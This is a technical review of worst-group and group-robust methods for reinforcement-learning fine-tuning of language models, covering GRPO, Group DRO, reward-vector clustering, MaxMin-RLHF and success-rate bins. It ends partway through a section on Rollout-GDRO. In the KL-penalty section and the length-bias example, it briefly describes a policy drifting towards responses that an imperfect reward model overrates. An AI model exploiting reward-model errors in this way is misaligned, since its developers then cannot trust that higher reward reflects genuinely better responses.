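# Finding groups in training data without labels and training a reinforcement-learning policy for the hardest one

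## Worst-group training and the missing labels

Worst-group training is a family of machine-learning methods for improving a model on the part of its data where it performs worst, even if this lowers its average performance. Researchers did much of the early work on image and text classifiers and have since applied the methods to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that helps turn a raw language model into an assistant or a solver of mathematics problems. Most versions need every training example to be labeled with its group, but such labels often do not exist. Newer methods therefore use an algorithm to sort the data into groups, then train the model hardest on the group where it performs worst.

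### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes how this applies to text. Each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and a whole response is one episode. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rollout, or trajectory, is one complete response sampled from the policy.

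Rewards come from different places. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the response with it. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is any good, and for tasks like that developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model stands in for the human judge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives a recipe that much later work follows. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. The team then trained a reward model to give a score $r(x,y)$ to response $y$ on prompt $x$, by minimising

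$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over pairs in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. Finally the policy trained on a separate set of prompts, with these scores as its reward.

Reward models make mistakes. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the preferences of labellers outside their training set with about 70% accuracy. When an algorithm picks out a group of prompts for its low reward, the responses may therefore be bad, or the reward model may only be misjudging them.

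A policy under pressure to raise an imperfect score tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A penalty lowers the reward for a response that the new policy $\pi_\theta$ makes much more likely than the reference model did, and $\beta$ sets how much. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) say the penalty keeps responses varied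 and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. Two recent papers on mathematics, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *AgentMath* (2025), omit the penalty to give the policy more room to explore. *Reasoning Curriculum* rewards only correct answers, so there is no learned reward model to exploit, which probably makes the omission safer there than it would be for an assistant.

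### PPO and GRPO

A raw reward is a poor guide to which responses training should make more likely. A reward of 0.6 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.2 but bad on one where it usually gets 0.9. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is the response's reward minus a baseline. The two algorithms that matter here differ mainly in how they get that baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, normally takes it from a critic. This is a learned function that predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect from a given state. PPO samples a batch of rollouts, computes an advantage $A$ for each token, and takes several gradient steps to increase

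$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. With $\epsilon=0.2$, once a good token has become 20% likelier, making it likelier still earns nothing, and so one lucky batch cannot drag the policy far. On seven simulated robotics tasks this setting reached an average normalised score of 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty the score was −0.39, mostly because on one task the policy ended up worse than a random one.

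*DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with the critic. In a language model the critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the reward arrives only at the last token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples several responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

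Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. The clipping stays, and the KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss. If one of four responses to a problem is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant called DAPO, which discards prompts whose responses are all wrong or all right.

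GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt, so the calculation doesn't account for the policy doing well on one kind of prompt and badly on another. PPO's critic learns that some prompts get lower rewards, but subtracting the baseline removes that difference.

### The average and the worst group

A policy might have a mean reward of 0.9 on 80% of its training prompts and 0.3 on the other 20%. Its overall mean is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$. By that measure the policy looks decent, even though it mostly fails on one prompt in five. Training to maximize the overall mean can also widen the gap between the two groups. An update that raised the larger group's mean to 1.0 and lowered the smaller group's to 0.1 would raise the overall mean to 0.82.

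Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average with the worst group. Divide the prompts into groups, write $L_g(\theta)$ for the mean loss of policy $\theta$ on group $g$, and solve

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

If the loss is one minus the reward, the policy above has losses of 0.1 and 0.7, and Group DRO counts only the 0.7. The update that improved the average would raise that loss to 0.9, so Group DRO rules it out. Most algorithms work with an equivalent form, $\min_\theta\max_q\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, in which an adversary chooses weights $q_g$ that add up to one. The sum is linear in the weights, so it is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, though practical algorithms usually shift the weights gradually. Under GRPO, when every response to a prompt fails, the advantages are zero, and increasing the weight leaves them at zero.

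Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the objective from earlier work to classifiers that rely on spurious features, which go with the right answer in the training data without causing it. They built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 56 showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary network got 97.3% of the test pictures right on average and 60.0% in its worst group, which is consistent with it having partly learned to use the background.

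The team defined the groups using what it already knew, with one group for each combination of bird and background. A model can be trained for robustness without this prior knowledge, for instance to every distribution within some distance of the training data, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can produce overly pessimistic models, trained for distributions that will never occur in practice. In the extreme case where each example is its own group, the worst group may just be a mislabeled example.

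The objective was also not enough by itself. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups, so minimizing the largest group loss has little further effect. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlated with gender, worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% with or without Group DRO. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training, but lost about three points of average accuracy.

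The word *group* has different meanings in GRPO and Group DRO. A rollout group is the set of responses that GRPO samples for one prompt. A data group is a set of training prompts or trajectories that researchers treat as one unit when they compare performance. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine the two methods in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* and warn readers about the two meanings. Each of their rollout groups contains four responses, while each data group contains all the prompts whose success rates fall within a given range.

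The abbreviation GRPO is also ambiguous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), published a few months after *DeepSeekMath*, uses it for a different algorithm, which has no rollout groups. This algorithm builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and it minimises the loss of the worst data group. The paper also calls it GR-DPO, which is the better name to use.

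### Why the labels are missing

Worst-group training transfers to language models fairly directly when the groups are labeled. Ramesh and colleagues knew which population each preference in their opinion data came from, and they improved results for the populations that ordinary training served worst. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reweights the known tasks in a training mixture, and it raised performance on the weakest task while average accuracy stayed competitive. Many training sets, however, have no group or task labels.

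The most obvious reason group labels are missing is cost. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage had no human labels. Contractors did sort prompts from the reward model's dataset by use case, but that is only one of many ways to group the data. Zheng and colleagues point out that a good criterion for grouping is hard to find even for someone willing to pay for the labelling.

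Group labels may also be missing for privacy reasons, because people may not want to disclose, and companies may not want to store, the attributes along which a model is most likely to treat people unequally. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert, 2026) presents an algorithm that trains for the worst group under differential privacy, a guarantee that the finished model reveals very little about whether any one record was in the data. The two goals conflict because privacy caps each record's influence on an update, while worst-group training needs records from small, difficult groups to have more influence. The algorithm adjusts both the sampling rate and the cap for each group, and it achieves higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods. However, it still needs a group label on every training record, and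 its privacy guarantee covers a record's features and target but not its group membership.

Other labels are missing because nobody has thought of them. Sagawa and colleagues could define the Waterbirds groups because they had put the birds on the backgrounds themselves. A team that trains an assistant would have to suspect in advance every failure it wanted to correct, such as the policy failing on prompts that contain a table.

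A classifier trains on fixed examples, but in reinforcement learning the rollouts come from the current policy, so the material to be grouped changes as the policy does. Zheng and colleagues give this as a reason to keep inferring groups throughout training. The argument is strong for labels that describe responses, such as "evasive" or "wrong at the second step". It is weaker for labels that describe prompts, since a question about tax law remains one however the policy answers it. Difficulty labels, however, also go out of date as the policy changes. Panaganti and colleagues note that a dataset's own difficulty rating, such as "Level 5", often fails to match what a particular model gets wrong.

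### What a discovered group might be

Without group labels, a method must first form the groups, then train the policy with extra weight on the worst one, and finally test whether the groups correspond to anything real. The test is necessary because reward on the worst group can rise even if the grouping is arbitrary. What to test for depends on the purpose of the groups, and the literature often conflates different purposes.

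Suppose an algorithm returns the 20% of prompts on which the policy's average reward is 0.3. That is enough for someone who only wants to train more on hard examples, because "hard" here means low reward. Panaganti and colleagues similarly group prompts by success rate. But a group with low success rates could mix number theory problems, geometry problems, and problems whose answer key is wrong.

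A domain is a real kind of task, topic, user or source, such as questions in Portuguese or questions from nurses, that would exist whether or not the policy did badly on it. The low-scoring 20% of prompts might be one domain or small parts of thirty. The low score doesn't show which, because the algorithm may have used that score to sort the prompts.

Sagawa and colleagues used Group DRO for a different reason, to stop models from relying on the wrong features. If labellers happened to prefer longer responses and the reward model learned to score length, the prompts with a mean reward of 0.3 might be the ones with short correct answers. Those prompts need not be hard, and they could come from every domain. The remedy is to repair the reward model, because extra training on those prompts would mostly teach the policy to pad its responses.

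Published terminology does not help much. Zheng and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "groups" and "domains" interchangeably, and Panaganti and colleagues write "groups (domains)" when they set out Group DRO, although their own groups are bands of difficulty. The Waterbirds dataset may have encouraged the habit. Its images of waterbirds on land are hard for an ordinary classifier, form a recognisable kind of picture, and expose a reliance on backgrounds, so a method that finds them appears to meet every aim at once. In a language model's training data, a group can meet some of these aims but not others, as the short answers do, and the information an algorithm uses to form its groups largely determines which aims it can serve.

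## Forming groups by clustering features, rewards or preferences

The most direct way to form data groups without labels is to describe each example by a list of numbers, cluster the lists, and treat each cluster as a group. The usual algorithm, k-means, places $k$ centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It returns $k$ clusters even when the data has no natural divisions. Much of the outcome therefore depends on choices researchers make beforehand: which numbers describe an example, how many clusters to form, and whether to recompute the clusters as the model learns.

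### Features from a trained classifier

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method of this kind, GEORGE, for image classifiers whose labels are too coarse. For example, a skin-lesion dataset may label images only as benign or malignant, although each class contains several kinds of image and the classifier may fail on one of them.

GEORGE first trains an ordinary classifier on the coarse labels. It then takes the activations of the layer just before the output as each picture's features, reduces their dimension, and clusters them separately within each class. Finally, it trains a new classifier with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

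A classifier's predictions depend only on the features, so if it is more accurate on one hidden subclass than another, the two must have different distributions of features. This is a good reason to expect the features to contain the information needed to distinguish the subclasses, but it doesn't guarantee that a clustering algorithm will draw its boundary between them.

K-means and a similar method often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare subclasses on which the classifier did badly. Using more clusters helps up to a point, but with too many, some clusters are spurious and the accuracy on the worst cluster becomes an unstable and overly pessimistic measure. Sohoni and colleagues therefore chose the number of clusters, $k$, with a score that compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. They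 then split the clusters further to find small ones and filtered out splits that looked spurious.

On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%, although its clusters were far from pure. In every run, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but the team's threshold for a match allowed those pictures to make up as little as 19% of the cluster. Only 5% of all waterbird pictures showed the birds on land, so even a cluster that impure gave Group DRO a useful target.

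On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% for Group DRO with the true labels. The team then clustered features from an existing network pretrained on a large image collection. The precision of the cluster that best matched blond men rose from 0.14 to 0.93, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. However, the original features worked better on the other datasets, and the method could not automatically choose between the two sets of features.

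In the skin-lesion data, about half of the benign pictures contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, the clustering also divided the benign pictures without a patch, and at least 77% of the lesions in one of the resulting clusters had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The algorithm found this group without biopsy labels. Training on the clusters did not help. The classifier's area under the ROC curve on the biopsy cases went from 0.875 to 0.876, and Group DRO with the true labels also scored 0.875. Some pictures may be hard to tell from those of the other class, in which case giving them extra weight cannot help much.

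### Reward vectors in place of features

Someone could apply the same procedure to a language model by clustering embeddings of its prompts. The clusters would probably follow topic and wording, and a topic on which the policy does well half the time might stay in a single cluster. In *QoQ-Med*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead clustered the rewards that the policy's responses received.

QoQ-Med is a model that answers diagnostic questions about medical images, heart recordings and written records. Its 2.61 million training examples come from nine clinical domains, such as chest X-rays and mammograms. The type of data already identifies the domain, but the harder kinds of question within each domain are unlabeled. GRPO also weights every prompt equally, so the largest domains contribute most to the updates.

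The team's algorithm, Domain-aware Relative Policy Optimization (DRPO), regroups the prompts at every training step. It writes the rewards in each rollout group as a vector. Five responses might give (0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.3). Within each domain, it runs k-means on these vectors. It picks the number of clusters by the elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another one no longer improves the fit by much. For each domain and each cluster it then computes

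$$T=\sqrt{N}\,\bar r$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $\bar r$ their mean reward. It divides each response's GRPO advantage $A_i$ by both values:

$$A_i'=\frac{A_i}{T_{\text{domain}}\,T_{\text{cluster}}}$$

DRPO also multiplies the result by a factor based on the KL divergence to keep outliers from dominating an update. Finally, it rescales the whole batch to a standard deviation of one.

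Suppose that 1,000 prompts from one domain fall into a cluster of 800 with mean reward 0.9 and a cluster of 200 with mean reward 0.3. The values of $T$ are about 25.5 and 4.2, so a response in the smaller cluster counts six times as much as one in the larger. If the advantages are otherwise of similar size, the smaller cluster's share of the update rises from 20% to 60%. Group DRO would eventually move all the weight to the smaller cluster. DRPO moves only part of it, and it gives more weight to small clusters as well as hard ones, so a small cluster on which the policy already does well also gains weight.

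Averaged over eight types of medical image, DRPO reached an F1 score of 0.286, compared with 0.234 for PPO and 0.200 for GRPO in the same experiment. F1 combines the share of the model's positive diagnoses that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Dai and colleagues report a 43% improvement, which is relative to GRPO. The improvement over PPO was about 22%.

Most of the gain over GRPO came from the known domains. Scaling by domain alone brought F1 to 0.259, and adding the clusters raised it by a further 10.4%. The clusters helped most on MRI, where F1 rose from 0.505 to 0.652, but on pathology slides it fell from 0.449 to 0.303. The comparison includes no run with random clusters, so it can't show whether the clusters' gain came from the grouping or simply from varying the weights.

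### EQPO and missing demographic labels

*EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025), from a team that overlaps with DRPO's, applies the method to fairness. Medical models often do worse on some age groups or on one sex, and many clinical records omit these attributes. Equitable Group Relative Policy Optimization (EQPO) uses demographic labels as groups where they exist and otherwise clusters reward vectors within each dataset, as DRPO does within each domain. Its scaling formula is the same as DRPO's without the KL factor.

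The square root in the formula limits how far EQPO favours small groups. If one group is 100 times larger than another and both have the same mean reward, the smaller group's share of the update is about 1% under GRPO and about 9% under EQPO. Dividing by $N$ instead of $\sqrt N$ would make the shares equal. The team tried this and reports that the scaling factors then spanned several orders of magnitude and made training unstable.

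The experiments covered seven public datasets with about 280,000 examples, including X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, ultrasound and photographs of skin. Of these examples, 212,000 came from CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and only 362 came from a set of lung ultrasounds. The policy generated ten responses to each prompt, and each response received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Training used no KL penalty.

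With demographic labels, EQPO reduced the F1 gap between the best and worst demographic groups from 0.092 under GRPO to 0.053 on the model QoQ-Med3-8B, and raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.7%. On another model, MedGemma-4B, the gap fell from 0.080 to 0.072. F1 improved for 25 of 33 combinations of dataset and demographic group, but it dropped from 0.262 to 0.186 for patients aged 26 to 50 in HAM10000, one of the skin datasets.

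Without the labels, the F1 gap on QoQ-Med3-8B was 0.072, still smaller than GRPO's. On MedGemma-4B it was 0.107, larger than GRPO's 0.080, even though the label-free version had the highest average F1 of any method on that model. This could happen if the clusters follow difficulty rather than demographic group, because emphasizing hard cases can raise the average while widening the gap between groups.

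The clusters probably follow difficulty, because when rewards are only 0 or 1, a prompt's ten rewards contain little information beyond how many responses were correct. The order of the responses is arbitrary, but k-means compares the vectors position by position. For example, if one prompt's first five responses were correct and another's last five were, both have a success rate of 50%, but their vectors are $\sqrt{10}$ apart, while each is only $\sqrt 5$ from the vector of a prompt with no correct responses. Unless the implementation sorts the rewards first, their order adds noise to the grouping by success rate. Sorting prompts directly into success-rate bins avoids that noise.

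Dai and colleagues cluster by rewards rather than image features because they argue that two cases that are equally hard to diagnose should be handled the same way in training, however different the images look. The drawback is that a rare disease, a blurred scan and an incorrect reference diagnosis can all produce the same ten zero rewards. Dai and colleagues also expect EQPO to help with prompts that the policy always fails, but, as with Group DRO, reweighting leaves the advantages for those prompts at zero.

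### The random-cluster control

To test whether the reward vectors carried useful information, the EQPO team masked all demographic labels and trained QoQ-Med3-8B in three ways: with no clusters, with random clusters, and with clusters of reward vectors. Every disparity measure below compares real demographic groups. The false-discovery gap is the difference between groups in the percentage of positive diagnoses that are wrong.

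| Clusters | Largest F1 gap | Standard deviation of accuracy | False-discovery gap | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0924 | 5.34 | 27.49 | 0.2704 |
| Random | 0.0810 | 4.94 | 31.76 | 0.2870 |
| Reward-based | 0.0715 | 3.91 | 30.59 | 0.2944 |

Reward-based clusters reduced the largest F1 gap by 11.7% and the standard deviation of accuracy by 20.9% compared with random clusters. This is fair evidence that the reward-based clusters carry information, since a random division of the same data gives the algorithm only chance differences in size and reward to use.

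Random clusters, however, account for more than half of the total reduction in the F1 gap and a little over a quarter of the reduction in the standard deviation of accuracy. Varying the weights may itself help, or the runs may differ by chance, and the table doesn't give the spread between runs that would help to decide. The run with no clusters had smaller gaps in false discoveries and false positives than the run with reward-based clusters, which contradicts the team's statement that reward-based clusters beat both alternatives on every fairness measure.

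None of this shows that the clusters match demographic groups. If the worst-served patients had more of the hard cases, giving more weight to hard prompts could narrow demographic gaps regardless of what else the clusters contained.

Dai and colleagues compared the clusters with the masked labels after training. The adjusted Rand index was 0.109. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of examples belongs together, corrected for chance, so random clusters score about 0 and identical groupings score 1. Normalised mutual information was 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it isn't corrected for chance, so random clusters can score above 0. The team describes these results as a positive correlation with demographic categories. They are positive, but an adjusted Rand index of 0.109 is much closer to a random grouping than to a match.

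Two datasets looked better than the average. In the mammograms, patients aged 76 and over made up 33% of one cluster and 3% of the other. In HAM10000, 73% of one cluster were over 50. Responses in that cluster had an average scaling factor of 2.1, compared with 0.001 in the other. Cluster size can hardly explain this roughly 2,000-fold difference, because a batch held only 512 prompts and the formula uses the square root of the number in each cluster. Most of the difference must come from the mean reward, so the cluster with the higher factor probably consisted mostly of prompts that the policy almost always got wrong. Older patients may have been common there because their lesions were harder to diagnose.

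The clusters also stayed similar across checkpoints. That rules out pure noise, but a hard case usually stays hard for a while, so a grouping by difficulty would be stable too. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters may reflect the scanner or the hospital instead of the patients' demographics, and suggest checking this with studies across several institutions.

### Groups of people with different preferences

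Each prompt in the clinical datasets has one right answer, whoever asks, but when the data are preferences, two people can want opposite things from the same response. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for groups of people rather than prompts.

An ordinary reward model averages over everyone who supplied comparisons. Suppose 80% of users choose a long answer over a short one 90% of the time, and the other 20% do so 10% of the time. Overall, users choose the long answer in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of comparisons. A single reward model learns that average, and a policy trained on it writes long answers for everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting loss to a group, which grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In their test with two groups of simulated users, changing the ratio from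 1:1 to 10:1 reduced the reward model's accuracy on the minority's preferences from 70% to 42%.

MaxMin-RLHF fits several reward models with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, which resembles k-means with reward models in place of centres. It first assigns each user $h$ to the reward model that best predicts all of that user's choices:

$$u(h)=\arg\max_u\prod_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w)-r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

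where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons that user $h$ made. It then retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the assignments settle. The number of groups is fixed in advance, and the data must record which comparisons came from the same person, though not who that person is.

At each iteration of policy training, the algorithm computes the policy's mean reward under each group's reward model, then makes a PPO update on the reward of the group with the lowest mean. This is Group DRO with groups of people, each with its own reward function.

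The groups' rewards are hard to compare because the loss for training a reward model depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score from one group's model leaves the loss unchanged, but it could change which group has the lowest mean reward. Unless the reward models are put on a common scale, the "least satisfied" group may be the one whose model happens to give low scores.

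In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 60 training users from written descriptions of two opposed preferences, with 30 users for each. The team set the number of groups to two, and after the fourth iteration the algorithm had sorted every user correctly. This test was easy compared with grouping real users, who differ in many ways at once and form an unknown number of groups. A group with three members in a sample of 60 would also be much harder to find than one with 30.

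The policy results call for similar caution. On one pair of groups, with GPT-4 as judge, the MaxMin policy's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's preferences and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained with a single reward model on a 10:1 mixture of the two groups' data scored 55.1% and 45.1%, so the minority appears to gain about 15 points. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group gives a fairer baseline, because MaxMin-RLHF also used equal numbers to train its reward models. The policy trained with that single model scored 56.0% and 52.0%. Across the three pairs of groups, the second group gained 2 to 8 points over this baseline, on a test set of 50 prompts.

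Later work has partly moved away from the design. *MPO* (2025) argues that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that using several reward models with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, and proposes a post-processing method instead. *MixDPO* (2026) drops the groups. It treats preference strength as varying continuously between comparisons, and gives less weight to weak or ambiguous preferences. This avoids having to choose a number of groups, but it leaves no worst group to train on, and a minority whose choices look inconsistent with everyone else's might lose influence. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) still lists latent user types among the promising ways to find structure in preference data, but proposes using that structure to personalise responses.

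Personalisation addresses a limit of a single max-min policy. Such a policy can treat groups of prompts differently because the prompt is its input. But if the groups consist of people, two users can send identical prompts, and a policy with no other information has to give both the same distribution of answers. The best it can do is compromise, unless it can infer which group a user belongs to.

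### Acting on an uncertain guess about the group

*Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that face several groups of control tasks and do have to guess which group the current task belongs to, because they are not told. In one example, the agent lands a simulated spacecraft whose left and right engines work normally in one group of tasks and are swapped in the other. Engine power also varies within each group.

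In their model, the Group Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Process, the agent has a belief, meaning a probability for each group. The probabilities start equal in every episode, and the agent updates them by Bayes' rule after each step. For example, if it fires the left engine and the craft moves the wrong way, the probability of the swapped group goes up. The policy chooses its action based on the state and the belief.

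The belief may be wrong, and the method guards against that by training for the worst belief in a small neighbourhood of the current one:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\hat b\in\mathcal C(b)}\ \sum_z \hat b(z)\,V_z(\pi)$$

Here $V_z(\pi)$ is the expected return on group $z$, and $\mathcal C(b)$ contains the beliefs that differ from $b$ by at most $\xi$. The full version applies the minimum at every step of an episode.

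Suppose the agent gives the normal engines a probability of 0.7, and a policy would earn 10 with normal engines and 2 with swapped ones. The policy's expected return under that belief is 7.6. With $\xi=0.2$, the worst permitted belief is 50:50, which gives an expected return of 6. Training for the worst group regardless of the evidence would consider only the return of 2. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that assumes every other driver is aggressive, whatever it has seen them do, so it waits until the road is clear and blocks traffic.

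They tested the method on the lander, on a simulated running robot with one disabled joint, and on a football game. In all three, it reached a higher average return than a version that ignored the groups and held a belief over individual tasks. The running robot had 18 tasks in six groups, with one group for each joint that could fail. Errors in a belief over six groups can do less damage than errors of the same size in a belief over 18 separate tasks, because tasks within a group stay in fixed proportions. On the robot, increasing the neighbourhood size $\xi$ to 0.2 made the policy more robust to errors in its belief, while values of 0.25 and above easily made training unstable.

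The researchers defined these groups themselves by choosing which engine setting or joint distinguished them, so the agent only had to recognise existing groups. EQPO and MaxMin-RLHF have to find the groups as well, yet they treat each assignment as certain. A prompt with a true success rate of 50% will give either at most two or at least eight correct answers out of ten about 11% of the time. K-means may then group it with much harder or much easier prompts, and the weights for that update will be computed as if the placement were correct.

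## Forming groups by the policy's current success rate

When rewards are only 0 or 1, clustering reward vectors mostly recovers how often the policy solves each prompt. Panaganti and colleagues instead group prompts directly by success rate. Their "online difficulty classifier" keeps a running average of each prompt's success rate and assigns the prompt to one of ten bins, without a trained model. Two separate algorithms use the bins. Prompt-GDRO changes how much each prompt counts in an update, and Rollout-GDRO changes how many responses the policy writes for each prompt.

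### From responses to bins

Each time a prompt comes up in training, the policy writes $k$ responses, with $k=8$ in the experiments, and a program checks the answers. The classifier records $c_t(x)=1$ if at least one response is correct and $c_t(x)=0$ if none is. It then averages the last $H$ records:

$$\hat p_t(x)=\frac1H\sum_{s=t-H+1}^{t}c_s(x)$$

Each prompt belongs to a bin based on its estimated pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight responses is correct. The bins are 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to 1. A prompt changes bins only when its estimate passes a boundary by a margin $\delta$, since chance alone could push the estimate back and forth across the boundary.

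Suppose $H=8$ and $\delta=0.04$, and a prompt's last eight records, oldest first, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Its estimate is 0.5, and it sits in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Three more visits might go like this:

| Visit | Correct responses | New record | Oldest record, now dropped | Estimate | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5–0.6 |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.7–0.8 |
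| 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.6–0.7 |

On visit 1, the estimate passes 0.6 by only 0.025, so the prompt stays in its bin. On visit 2, it passes 0.7 by 0.05, and the prompt moves up. On visit 3, it falls to 0.075 below 0.7, and the prompt moves down. The estimate is the same after visits 1 and 3, but the prompt is in different bins because the margin makes its bin depend partly on its previous one.

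Pass@8 counts three correct responses the same as one, so it rises quickly with the policy's success rate. If each response is correct with probability $p$, pass@8 is $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 57% at $p=10\%$ and 90% at $p=25\%$. The top bin therefore holds every prompt that the policy solves more than about a quarter of the time, including those it always solves. The other nine bins cover lower success rates, and the lowest holds prompts with a success rate under about 1.3% per response.

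Each prompt also comes up rarely. With about 14,100 training prompts and 256 in each batch, the policy sees a given prompt roughly once every 55 updates. A window of eight visits therefore covers about 440 updates, during which the policy may have changed a good deal. A window of four visits is more current, but it allows only five possible estimates, which leaves half the bins empty. In preliminary trials, Panaganti and colleagues often got the best performance with around six bins, though they don't regard this as a firm result.

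### Prompt-GDRO

Prompt-GDRO keeps a score $S_t(b)$ for each bin $b$. After every batch it moves the score a little towards the mean loss $\bar\ell_t(b)$ of the prompts in that bin, then turns the score into a weight:

$$S_t(b)=0.88\,S_{t-1}(b)+0.12\,\bar\ell_t(b),\qquad \omega_t(b)=e^{0.65\,S_t(b)}$$

The algorithm caps the score and multiplies the GRPO advantages of every response in the bin by the weight $\omega_t(b)$, which is at most 15. If a bin's score is 0.2 and its mean loss in the next batch is 0.6, the score rises to 0.248 and the weight from 1.14 to 1.17. The bin with the highest score gets the most weight but never all of it, so the algorithm follows a softened version of the worst-group objective.

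Using the mean loss instead of the total stops a large bin from dominating through size alone. In their settings, Panaganti and colleagues also divide the loss by the bin's share of the batch. This favors rare bins, which can outscore common ones with the same positive mean loss.

The loss may not measure difficulty. The paper defines it as the negative of GRPO's clipped objective plus a small KL penalty. GRPO standardises the advantages within each rollout group, so they average zero for every prompt. Until the policy has moved away from the version that generated the responses, the clipped objective also averages zero, whether the policy solved the prompt once or seven times. Taken literally, this definition makes the score depend on how far the policy has moved and how rare the bin is, and only indirectly on how often the policy fails.

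This may help to explain why the weight, averaged over the later part of training, was concentrated on the bins from 0.6 to 0.9, which correspond to success rates of roughly 11% to 25% per response. The lowest bin, whose problems the policy almost never solves, got less. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven RL for LLM Reasoning*, the version of the work listed by the ICML conference, still describes the method as giving more weight to persistently difficult groups, but "moderately difficult" would be more accurate. This weighting is probably better than strict Group DRO's would have been, because most rollout groups in the lowest bin give no learning signal.

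### Rollout-GDRO and the square-root rule

Rollout-GDRO varies the number of responses per prompt by bin instead of changing the weights. Each bin gets between 2 and 12 responses per prompt, and the average over the batch must be 4, the number the GRPO baseline uses for every prompt.

The reasoning behind it starts from noise. GRPO estimates the direction of an update from a few sampled responses, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different direction. Let $q_b$ be bin $b$'s share of the batch, $n_b$ its number of responses per prompt, and $v_b$ a measure of how noisy the estimate is for prompts in that bin. Panaganti and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the noise in the whole update is at most proportional to

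$$\sum_b q_b\frac{v_b}{n_b}$$

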